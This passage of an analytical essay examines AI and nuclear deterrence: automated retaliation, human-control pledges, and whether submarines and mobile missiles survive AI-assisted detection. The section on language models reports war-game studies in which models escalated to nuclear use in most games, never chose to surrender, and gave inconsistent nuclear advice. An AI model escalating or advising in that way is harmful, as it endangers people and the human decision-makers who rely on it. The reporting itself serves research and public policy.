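| On willingness to defy the threat | Down; strong opposition to defying it was 20%, against 10.9% | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
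| On the perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

The first survey told readers of the automated version that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might let a leader override it. This change made the test harder. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later summary, puts the effect on belief among the public at over 13 points.

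The MPs' answers matter most because MPs are closest to the decision. Automation made them less willing to defy the threat, although they did not find an automated threat more believable than a human one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not reason with the other side. They may also have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if a machine was involved. The nine-point difference among 117 MPs is only about ten people, so another sample could show a smaller or larger effect. The surveys also presented it as fact that the machine existed and was on, which a real aggressor would have to prove.

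The theory behind the result is older than AI. Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, if the other driver sees it. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is fairly believable without such tricks, but a Russian threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia is not, because NATO could destroy Russia in return. A computer would carry out the threat anyway. Automation therefore adds most to the threats that are otherwise hardest to believe, including threats in support of conquest.

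Full automation would also be exceptionally dangerous. It could malfunction, and the machine in the scenario could also mistake routine activity for an attack because it responds to conventional missiles and aircraft. NATO aircraft fly near Russian forces in the Baltic region all the time, so this machine would have far more opportunities for error than one that responded only to a nuclear attack. If both sides automated their retaliation, neither could back down.

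Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to build such systems. For nuclear-armed states, they call stronger second-strike forces "the surest way to avoid getting caught in an automated threat trap". A country confident that it can retaliate has less reason to build its own dead hand, and an aggressor has to expect retaliation if its machine fires. The advice is sound for countries that fear decapitation, but it only partly addresses blackmail. Britain already has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty commitment to defend Estonia, and some MPs still became more willing to back down.

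### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Perimeter and the machine in the Estonia scenario follow fixed rules. Researchers have also tested how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, respond to situations that call for something like judgement. No one has seriously proposed letting one launch nuclear weapons, but armed forces are beginning to use them for analysis and advice.

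In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then chose an action at the same time, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. An accident could push a nuclear-level action one to three steps higher, and only the side responsible would know it was unintended.

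Tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for the battlefield, were used in 95 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear attack three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a less extreme action that the accident rule raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

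GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. If time pressure has this effect more widely, it weakens the case for automation, because shortage of time is the main reason for wanting it. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

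The 95 per cent figure is less alarming because the game's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more violent action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Twenty-one games are also too few for precise estimates, and developers have since released newer models. The results show that these models could treat nuclear weapons as ordinary tools when the rules made such weapons useful, but not how often the models would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

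A much larger test found more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, about half of them on escalation. They varied the country the model was advising, added sentences about threats to that country's survival, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

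Much of the difference between the two studies comes from what they counted. Payne counted games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once, over an average of about 16 turns. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to multiple-choice questions, with no opponent. Their more worrying result is that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent).

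Jensen and colleagues caution that some differences between countries may reflect real nuclear doctrines rather than bias. They also had no human answers for comparison, so the study cannot show whether experts would be more consistent. But an official who consults a model once in a crisis would not know whether asking again would produce the opposite advice. Lowther and McGiffin's rule that several algorithms must agree would catch only some of these cases.

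### Who has promised to keep people in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, sets out their wording, which varies a good deal.

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, when they committed to keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This covers warning and transmission as well as the decision itself. The Trump administration restated the American commitment in May 2026. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a narrower principle, that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

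The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. Even if a president's peacetime choices count as the decision, as Lowther and McGiffin argue, their automatic mode would be hard to reconcile with the act, because it would carry out that decision without any human action at the time.

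Russia told other governments in 2026 that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. This is consistent with a Perimeter system in which a crew takes the last step. In 2024, however, it had opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they lack a clear legal definition. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle.

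Votes at the United Nations show wide concern about autonomous weapons in general. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports one such General Assembly vote. Such votes express a political view but do not require nuclear-armed states to design their command systems in a particular way.

Most recently, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, China, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more kinds of weapon than the 2024 statement, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons specifically. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military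 AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

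### Why nobody can easily check

Governments have not agreed on what human control of nuclear weapons means. In American usage, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon needs that person's authorisation to strike, and "on the loop" if the weapon can strike by itself but the person can stop it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the person in the loop of a nuclear command system has historically also checked the warning information and dealt with technical faults. An officer who only confirms a computer's recommendation could meet the minimum definition without doing that checking. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) describes national positions as unclear and key terms as lacking a shared definition.

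Even with clear definitions, inspection would remain a problem. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but software looks the same from outside whether or not it needs a person to approve a launch. A country could also switch its equipment from manual to automatic mode in a crisis, after any inspectors had left. To prove that it had no automatic mode, it would have to show rivals the code of its nuclear command system, which might reveal weaknesses they could attack.

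An aggressor that really had such a machine would want others to believe in it but could not safely show them the code, so rivals would suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think that human informants and intercepted messages could help settle whether such a machine is real, though a target might back down even if it thought the machine was only fairly likely to exist.

They nevertheless favour a binding agreement against automated launch. It would make a breach more politically damaging, and each country could write the ban into its own law. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, also proposed technical talks on "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also acknowledges the problem of verification and recommends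 limits that states impose on themselves. Such limits can protect a country from a mistake by its own machine, even if its rivals cannot confirm that it observes them.

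## Can submarines guarantee retaliation?

A country that leaves the launch decision to people needs weapons that will survive until they decide. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states keep some of their nuclear weapons on ballistic missile submarines, which can stay underwater for months and fire long-range missiles without surfacing. These submarines need no host state's permission to operate on the open sea, and an enemy cannot aim at them in advance as it could at a base abroad.

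Seawater blocks light and radar, so submarine hunters mostly listen. To reduce noise, shipbuilders isolate the machinery from the hull and quiet the propeller, and captains patrol slowly. In 2009 a British missile submarine and a French one collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites the accident as a sign of how hard nuclear-powered submarines are to detect, even for each other.

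### How much sea, and how many boats

A submarine can hide anywhere within missile range of its targets. On a globe of radius R, the area within a distance r of a target is:

A = 2πR²(1 − cos(r/R))

The first Polaris missile, which entered service in 1960, could fly about 2,200 km. To hit a given target, a submarine had to be within a surrounding area of roughly 15 million square kilometres, land included. The Trident II missile on today's American submarines can fly about 12,000 km, which expands that area about 22 times, to some 330 million square kilometres, or nearly two-thirds of the Earth's surface. Coy (2025) points out in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* that a circle of that radius around Beijing takes in most of the Pacific and Indian Oceans.

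Submarines also spend much of their lives in port. If each boat patrolled for three months and then needed six months for repairs, training and supplies, three boats could take turns so that one was always at sea. A fourth would fill in whenever one of them needed a refit lasting years. Britain and France have four boats each. Britain has kept at least one at sea since 1969, and France since 1972. Four boats leave little margin for delays. When the refit of HMS Vanguard stretched to about seven years, crews on the other three British boats eventually made patrols of around six months.

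Submarines are expensive because a country has to pay for about four to keep one hidden at sea. An older estimate from the Naval Submarine League put the cost of replacing the American missile submarines at over $97 billion.

Having several submarines at sea greatly improves the odds that at least one survives a first strike, provided the risks to each are independent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of three survives is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 per cent. One may be enough to retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one would not win in any meaningful sense.

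The 99.9 per cent figure is correct only if the boats are lost independently. A new sensor that can find one submarine can probably find its sister ships, and a spy who steals the patrol schedule can probably find them all. The table keeps each boat's chance of survival at 90 per cent and varies only how much of the danger the boats share.

| Source of the 10 per cent risk | One boat | Three boats | Ten boats |
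|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents of search | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| Half of it from a breakthrough that exposes every boat | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| All of it from such a breakthrough | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, a 5 per cent chance of a breakthrough makes total loss 50 times as likely for the three-boat force, and building seven more boats barely reduces that risk. A navy worried about a breakthrough should therefore spend on research into detection, or on a second kind of launcher, before buying more of the same submarine.

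### Open ocean or protected home waters

American submarines sail straight into the Atlantic and Pacific, where they have tens of millions of square kilometres to patrol, largely without escorts. British and French boats also rely on the open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home, in protected areas that strategists call bastions, because their submarines have been noisier and must pass near American allies to reach the open ocean. The Russian boats probably use the Barents and Kara Seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. The Chinese boats probably use the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea and parts of the East China Sea.

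A bastion is smaller than an ocean, but hunting submarines there is dangerous because the owner can defend it with aircraft, mines, attack submarines and seabed sensors. Russia has developed Surrogat, an underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 km that can imitate a submarine and lead pursuers away. A missile submarine can also deliberately pass a friendly sensor so that the sensor can detect any boat following it.

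Stefanick worked through an American search of such an area. Five Russian or Chinese submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres, each in its own fifth of the area, and two American attack submarines search each fifth. They move at 10 km an hour and detect anything within 10 km, so the pair covers 400 square kilometres an hour. At that rate they would cover the whole 600,000 in about 63 days, and would be certain to find a stationary boat. A moving boat can slip into water that they have already searched. The chance of finding it after a time t is then approximately:

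P = 1 − e^(−Ct/A)

where C is the area that the pair covers in an hour and A is the area they must search. This gives 63 per cent after 63 days, and it takes about 180 days to reach 95 per cent. The chance of finding all five boats is about 77 per cent after 180 days but only about 10 per cent after 60.

These figures overstate how well the hunters would do, because Stefanick assumed that they had no false alarms, knew each boat's patrol area and met no resistance. The hunters would also have to keep following every boat they found, because a first strike has to destroy all of them at nearly the same time. Ten attack submarines are about a fifth of the American attack submarine fleet, which would have many other tasks in a war. The same search for American boats, whose patrol areas are roughly ten times as large, would take about five years to reach 95 per cent.

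The defenders of a bastion also search for the hunter. If the hunter is three times as likely each day to run into a hidden sensor as to find the missile submarine, the defenders have a 75 per cent chance of making the first detection. They can improve those odds by laying more sensors. Stefanick concludes that new technology will help to protect missile submarines sooner and more cheaply than it will help to find them. His argument is persuasive for waters that Russia or China controls, but protecting those waters ties down ships and aircraft that both navies would want elsewhere.

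### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START arms treaty with Russia for the United States, argued in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that sensors everywhere, with AI to sort their data, could expose every kind of hidden second-strike force held by the major nuclear powers within 20 or 25 years. Because these states compete closely in the same technologies, she expects them to reach "transparency parity" at about the same time, after a risky period in which some are ahead.

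Her case is much stronger for missiles on land, which satellites can already photograph, than for submarines. She wrote that she had long been sceptical that the seas would become transparent, but that quantum sensing had made her wonder. The essay gives no detection range or search rate from which to estimate the risk.

Others have been more definite that submarines will become easier to find. In 2015 Bryan Clark, a former submariner, argued that low-frequency sonar, flashing lights and greater computing power were already making them much easier to detect, according to Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015). *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, examined the next 30 years. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) summarised its conclusion that the advantages of missile submarines were "likely to evaporate".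 David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, wrote in 2025 that this might happen by the 2030s.

Sensors can detect a submerged submarine only at short range. Stefanick gathered most of the figures in the table, including calculations by Chinese naval researchers for the Miyako Strait, between Japan's southern islands. Coy's thesis gives the manufacturer's claimed range for a magnetic detector already in use.

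| Method | Range | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Long listening array on the seabed | 5–63 km for a slow submarine; 50–90 km for a fast one | Varies with depth, noise and season |
| Listening array towed by a ship | 1–6 km for a slow submarine; 3–49 km for a fast one | The ship must already be close |
| Active sonar in the Yellow Sea, which sends out sound and listens for echoes | Typically 3.5–5 km | The submarine can hear it from much farther away |
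| Magnetic detector in service | 1.2 km | The signal fades very quickly with distance |
| Quantum magnetic detector | 6 km, by some claims | Natural magnetic noise and decoys |

Even a long detection range may give only a rough position. At its peak, the American seabed listening system could place a submarine only within a radius of about 97 km, according to Finabel (2026). Aircraft then had to search that area of some 30,000 square kilometres. Shipping is also making the sea noisier, which helps submarines hide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming water shortens the range of sonar in most of the areas it examined.

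Quantum sensors can detect the disturbance that a submarine's steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, but that disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance. Coy calculated that a sensor ten times as sensitive could detect a submarine only a little more than twice as far away. Extending the range from 1.2 km to the claimed 6 km would take 125 times the sensitivity, and matching the 10 km that Stefanick assumed would take nearly 600 times. A more sensitive sensor also picks up more of the natural variation in the field. Chinese researchers have tested a quantum detector on a drone, but Horowitz (2026) notes in *China's Undersea Strategy* that finding submarines this way would take an enormous network of sensors even in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea.

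Satellites can cover the distances, but their sensors cannot penetrate far into the water. A laser in orbit would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times, and cloud, which blocks lasers, covers the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the time. Radar works through cloud and can sometimes detect the surface wake of a fast, shallow submarine. But missile submarines patrol slowly and at depth, and Stefanick found no evidence that radar could track one reliably.

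Drones could in principle carry short-range sensors everywhere. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* advises the American military to assume that drones will eventually be able to track its missile submarines. A small drone cannot follow a submarine for a whole patrol, so it has to hand over to another, and nobody knows in advance where. Stefanick estimated that if drones can signal to each other over 10 km, covering 10 million square kilometres takes about 100,000 of them, plus many more in transit or under repair. A signal that carries 10 km would probably also alert the submarine.

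China is testing two underwater drones about 40 metres long, with a claimed range of 18,500 km. Longer range would mean fewer handovers, but the diesel engines that usually provide it are noisy. A quiet nuclear-powered drone would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

### What AI can add

Those who expect the oceans to become transparent reply that no single sensor has to succeed, because AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic detectors, satellites and drones that mean little separately. China's "Transparent Ocean" programme follows this idea, with five layers, from seabed cables to satellites, joined by an AI system that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". Horowitz told a US congressional commission in February 2026 that the programme was still in research and prototyping. He thought AI was unlikely to make whole oceans transparent, but saw a growing threat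 to American submarines in the narrow seas near China.

A Chinese study of August 2025, led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, described an AI system that could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent, Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, questioned the claim and said the Chinese articles promoting it might have had state approval, according to Asia Times. The study also modelled a hunt in a naval battle, so it provides little evidence about the earlier problem of finding a missile submarine somewhere in an ocean.

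False alarms limit what AI can do with weak data. If 100,000 sensors each checked for a submarine once a minute, with one false alarm in every million checks, the network would produce 144 false alarms a day while looking for perhaps ten real submarines. Software can discard many of these by checking whether a series of contacts moves as a submarine would. But above a certain density of false alarms, tracking programs lose their targets even with unlimited computing power. The defender can raise the density cheaply, for instance by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

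In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the main emerging technologies for detecting submarines and found that only one, AI processing of passive sonar, could improve detection. He called the gains so far evolutionary and said a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades was highly unlikely. In an earlier summary of his work, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez explains that quantum sensors do not address the present obstacles to detection, while lasers and other sensors in space would need implausible advances.

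The best argument against Sanchez and Stefanick is in AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. It argues that hidden forces have been safe more because finding them is expensive than because of physics, so a country with a large lead in AI might be able to afford the search. If automated factories could make 100,000 drones cheaply, one of Stefanick's main objections would be weaker. The drones would still have to detect a very quiet submarine and report it without being noticed, and the defender could use cheap manufacturing to build decoys.

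Sanchez also judged AI by openly published research, and AI has been improving very quickly, so his forecast about algorithms is less certain than the facts about how sound and magnetism fade with distance. For now, the evidence strongly favours submarines in the open ocean, but less so in shallow, crowded seas, where a permanent sensor network has much less water to cover. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that NASA had once used layers of sensors to make a small stretch of coastal water almost fully visible, but nobody could do the same across an entire ocean.

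### Ports, straits and pursuers

Satellites can locate submarines in port, and a first strike without warning would probably destroy them. In Stefanick's example, five of ten Russian submarines and five of eight Chinese ones are at sea, which leaves five Russian and three Chinese submarines in port. A country can send more to sea in a crisis, though this may look like preparation for war.

Submarines are also at risk on the way to their patrol areas. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet submarines heading for the Atlantic had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy could detect them. American attack submarines then followed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later said of the Soviet missile submarines, "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

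The Soviet experience is the strongest historical evidence that submarines cannot guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Union had a large fleet and an enormous ocean to hide it in, but for a time the United States could have sunk much of that fleet at short notice because Soviet submarines remained noisier than American ones. Modern Russian submarines have largely closed the gap and Chinese ones are getting quieter, so Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage.

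The crew of a surviving submarine still needs an order to launch. Seawater blocks most radio waves, and a crew that cannot receive messages from its government depends on instructions prepared beforehand, such as Britain's letters of last resort.

### Why smaller nuclear powers go to sea

Submarines can give Israel, Pakistan and North Korea more distance from an attacker than their own territory allows. Israel could lose all its land bases to a handful of warheads. Pakistan is larger, but much of it lies within easy reach of India. North Korea expects American aircraft and missiles to hunt its launchers from the first hours of a war. India has more land but has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces must be able to survive an attack.

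| Country | Submarines | Missile and reported range | Area within range of one target, land included |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Two nuclear-powered boats in service and a third in final trials at the end of 2025 | K-15, 750 km; K-4, 3,500 km | 1.8 million km²; 38 million km² |
| Israel | Five diesel-electric boats, which it has never said carry nuclear weapons | Cruise missile, perhaps 1,500 km | 7 million km² |
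| Pakistan | Eight diesel-electric boats on order from China, four of them launched by the end of 2025 | Babur-3 cruise missile, 450 km | 0.6 million km² |
| North Korea | An experimental boat and a larger one launched in 2023, both diesel-electric; a nuclear-powered boat under construction | Pukguksong-3, about 1,900 km | 11 million km² |

India is the closest to having a dependable force. A submarine armed with K-4 missiles can reach much of China from the Bay of Bengal, while one armed with K-15s would have to sail dangerously close. But two or three submarines are too few to keep one at sea all the time and leave any margin for repairs.

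The other three rely on diesel-electric submarines, which are very quiet on batteries but must regularly take in air to recharge them, unless they carry extra equipment that lets them stay underwater for a few weeks at low speed. Pakistan's missile has such a short range that its submarines would have to wait near the Indian coast, where the Indian navy is strongest. By DW's count, North Korea has about 90 submarines, more than the United States, but most are small coastal boats that cannot carry a ballistic missile.

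A weak submarine force can still deter, because an attacker can't be sure of finding every boat. But it can also tempt an enemy to attack. If a country has only one missile submarine, an enemy that sees it in port knows that none are at sea.

### When a conventional war looks like a first strike

In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would hunt Chinese attack submarines because they threaten its aircraft carriers. It would do some of this in or near the waters where China hides its missile submarines. An American crew with a faint sonar contact might not know which kind it had found. If it fired and sank a missile submarine, the Chinese government would know only that it had lost part of its ability to retaliate and that American forces were still searching.

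On Stefanick's figures, after 60 days of deliberate hunting the Americans would have about a 10 per cent chance of having found all five Chinese missile submarines, but a 99 per cent chance of having found at least one. The campaign would very likely frighten China without disarming it. Chinese leaders who feared losing the rest might put their land missiles on higher alert, delegate authority to fire, or threaten nuclear use to stop the hunt.

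The United States has sometimes wanted this pressure. Its Maritime Strategy of 1986 openly called for attacks on Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war. In 2018 the head of US Pacific Command said that China's missile submarines "must be countered", without specifying how. American strategy documents no longer emphasise such attacks, but an adversary cannot confirm that the navy has given them up.

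Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI systems able to reliably locate submerged missile submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. A government that believed its enemy had such a system would feel pressure to act early, even if it was mistaken.

Secure submarines ease that pressure, but they may also make starting a conventional war look safer. Erickson (2026) expects a resilient force at sea to make Beijing more confident that it can manage American intervention in a regional conflict. David Logan, who studies Chinese nuclear strategy, has suggested that the United States might limit its anti-submarine operations against China's missile submarines and the forces that support them. That would lower the risk of nuclear escalation, but it would also let Chinese attack submarines threaten American ships from safer waters.

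## Can launchers at home survive by moving, hiding or multiplying?

A missile on land can receive orders by buried cable as well as by radio, so it avoids the submarine's main weakness. But an enemy knows which country to search, and satellites can photograph all of it. Most nuclear-armed states still keep a large part of their forces at home, in concrete silos, in tunnels, on trucks or at air bases.

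Silos once gave good protection because incoming warheads usually missed by too much to destroy them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that modern guidance has removed much of that protection. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their article, puts the chance of one warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent in 2017.

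Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives similar figures for American land-based missiles. Two Minuteman III warheads aimed at a Russian silo would have destroyed it 79 per cent of the time in 1985 and would do so about 96 per cent of the time now. Planners used to avoid aiming more than two warheads at one silo, because the first explosion could destroy the ones that followed. A modern warhead that reaches its target will usually destroy it, so later ones matter mainly when earlier ones have failed on the way. A warhead that fails this way never explodes and so can't destroy the next one, which makes it practical to send a third.

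In a field of 300 silos, 63 missiles would survive at Press's 1985 figure and 12 at his current one. A third warhead for each silo would cut the 12 to two or three. The calculation applies only if the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads land. A country that wants to wait before it retaliates therefore needs a better way to protect its missiles than concrete silos.

### Two hundred missiles among 4,600 shelters

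American planners in the 1970s had the same worry about Soviet accuracy. Their new missile, the MX, made the problem worse because it carried ten warheads, so an attacker who used two warheads on one silo could destroy ten. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter approved a plan for the Air Force to build 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah and move 200 missiles among them to hide which shelters were occupied.

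*MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a layout in which each missile would have its own group of 23 shelters, spaced about a mile apart. One shelter would hold the missile and the other 22 would hold decoys. A large truck would shuffle the missile and the decoys between shelters. If Soviet planners could not tell the missile from the decoys, they would have to attack all 23 shelters to be sure of destroying one missile.

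The expected number of survivors is:

Survivors = M × (1 − pW/S)

Here M is the number of missiles, S the number of shelters, W the number of attacking warheads and p the chance that a warhead destroys the shelter it is aimed at. The formula holds as long as W is no greater than S. OTA set p at 0.85 and wanted 100 missiles to survive. The Carter plan met that standard against an attack by up to 2,700 warheads. An attack of that size would have destroyed 100 missiles carrying 1,000 warheads, so the Soviet Union would have used more warheads than it destroyed.

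But OTA thought the Soviet Union could have as many as 7,000 warheads available for such an attack by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. The table extends OTA's calculation to larger systems. Where warheads outnumber shelters, the calculation uses the extra warheads for second or third shots.

| System | Cost to build and run for ten years (1980 dollars) | Missiles left after 2,700 warheads | After 7,000 | After 12,000 |
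|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 missiles, 4,600 shelters | $43.5 billion | 100 | 17 | 2 |
| 360 missiles, 8,250 shelters | $62.4 billion | 260 | 100 | 33 |
| 550 missiles, 12,500 shelters | $82.6 billion | 449 | 288 | 101 |

OTA's standard was strict, since even the 17 missiles in the top row would carry 170 warheads, enough to devastate the largest Soviet cities. But the trend was discouraging, because the United States would have had to keep building shelters for as long as the Soviet Union kept adding warheads.

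### Why the shelters were never built

The timing of construction made that race harder. To have 8,250 shelters by about 1991, the government would have had to decide by 1983 or 1984, before it knew how many warheads the Soviet Union would build. GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that nobody could predict the scheme's final size or cost.

The plan also depended on secrecy. A decoy had to match the missile in every way that a sensor might detect, including the amount and position of the metal inside it. OTA called this "the equivalent of a new technology" and thought some doubt would remain even after successful tests. If Soviet intelligence learned which shelters held the missiles, 400 warheads would be enough to aim two at each of those shelters.

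Hiding missiles from an attacker also makes them hard to count for a treaty. The design included openings in the shelters through which Soviet satellites could check for extra missiles, though GAO considered the openings unnecessary.

Building the shelters would have directly disturbed about 200 square miles of desert, and OTA feared that thousands more could become useless for grazing because plants recover so slowly there. At least 25,000 workers would have been needed, and together with their families and service workers they might have brought 250,000 people into thinly populated valleys. Residents would also have lived inside a target for thousands of nuclear warheads. OTA estimated that including the shelters in a general attack on American nuclear forces could cause up to five million additional deaths from fallout.

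Ranchers, environmental groups and, in May 1981, the leadership of the Mormon Church opposed the plan. According to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, the new Reagan administration was certain it wanted the missile but uneasy about the politics of the shelters. The administration appointed a panel to review the alternatives in March and dropped the plan in October. After further proposals failed, the Air Force put 50 MX missiles into existing silos, although the search for alternatives had begun because those silos were vulnerable.

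The plan failed mainly because it would have burdened the people living nearby and because nothing limited the number of Soviet warheads. The arithmetic was sound, and a country with empty land, a public unlikely to object and an enemy with a fixed number of warheads might find the plan attractive.

### Bombers on the runway and in the air

Bombers can also move weapons quickly, and a government can recall them after takeoff. On the ground, though, they are vulnerable at known airfields. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States spread more than 180 medium bombers among military and civilian airfields so that the Soviet Union could not destroy them at a few bases. Dispersal gives an enemy more airfields to hit, but the enemy may also read it as preparation for an attack. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe a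 newer danger. If satellites can detect preparations to disperse, an enemy that believes war is coming has a reason to strike before the aircraft scatter.

A bomber already in the air does not need warning to escape an attack on its base. From the early 1960s the United States kept about a dozen B-52s flying at all times with hydrogen bombs on board. On 17 January 1966 one of them collided with its refuelling tanker over the Spanish village of Palomares. Seven airmen died and four bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the US Navy took nearly three months to recover another from the sea.

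On 21 January 1968 another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland. One crew member died, and the explosives in all four bombs went off. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but the United States stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert almost immediately after the second.

By then, long-range missiles and submarines had made the flights less necessary, which helps to explain why two accidents were enough to end them. OTA reconsidered airborne alert in 1981 for large aircraft that would drop MX missiles and launch them in mid-air. Keeping the fleet always in the air would have cost $80–100 billion over ten years, about twice as much as the original shelter plan. Keeping the aircraft on the ground until an attack was cheaper, but they would have needed prompt warning of a submarine attack. If the enemy also hit the airfields where they could refuel,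 the president would have to use the missiles within five or six hours or lose them. That is much longer than launch on warning allows, but a submarine can wait for months.

### Missiles on roads and rails

A road-mobile missile travels on a heavy truck that also raises it upright and fires it. In a crisis, the trucks leave their garrison and spread out through forests, side roads and tunnels. A missile train can cover longer distances, but it must stay on tracks that an enemy has mapped. OTA rejected moving the MX by road because the missile weighed 87 tonnes, and it worried about accidents and sabotage on the railways. Russia's current road-mobile missile, the Yars, weighs about half as much.

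The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) explains that a mobile launcher needs a guard force with its own vehicles. Most countries also move the warhead with a separate crew to prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch. All these people have to communicate, and an enemy can monitor the traffic by satellite, by drone or through hacked security cameras. Mounting the warheads on the missiles would make the convoy smaller and reduce its communications, but it would also make a crash or a rebellious crew far more dangerous.

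Accidents, wear and expense also discourage states from keeping launchers on patrol. The blogger pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where a surprise attack could hit them at known locations. Mobility therefore protects mainly against an attack the victim sees coming. A country can reduce the risk by keeping some launchers on patrol at all times, as navies do with submarines.

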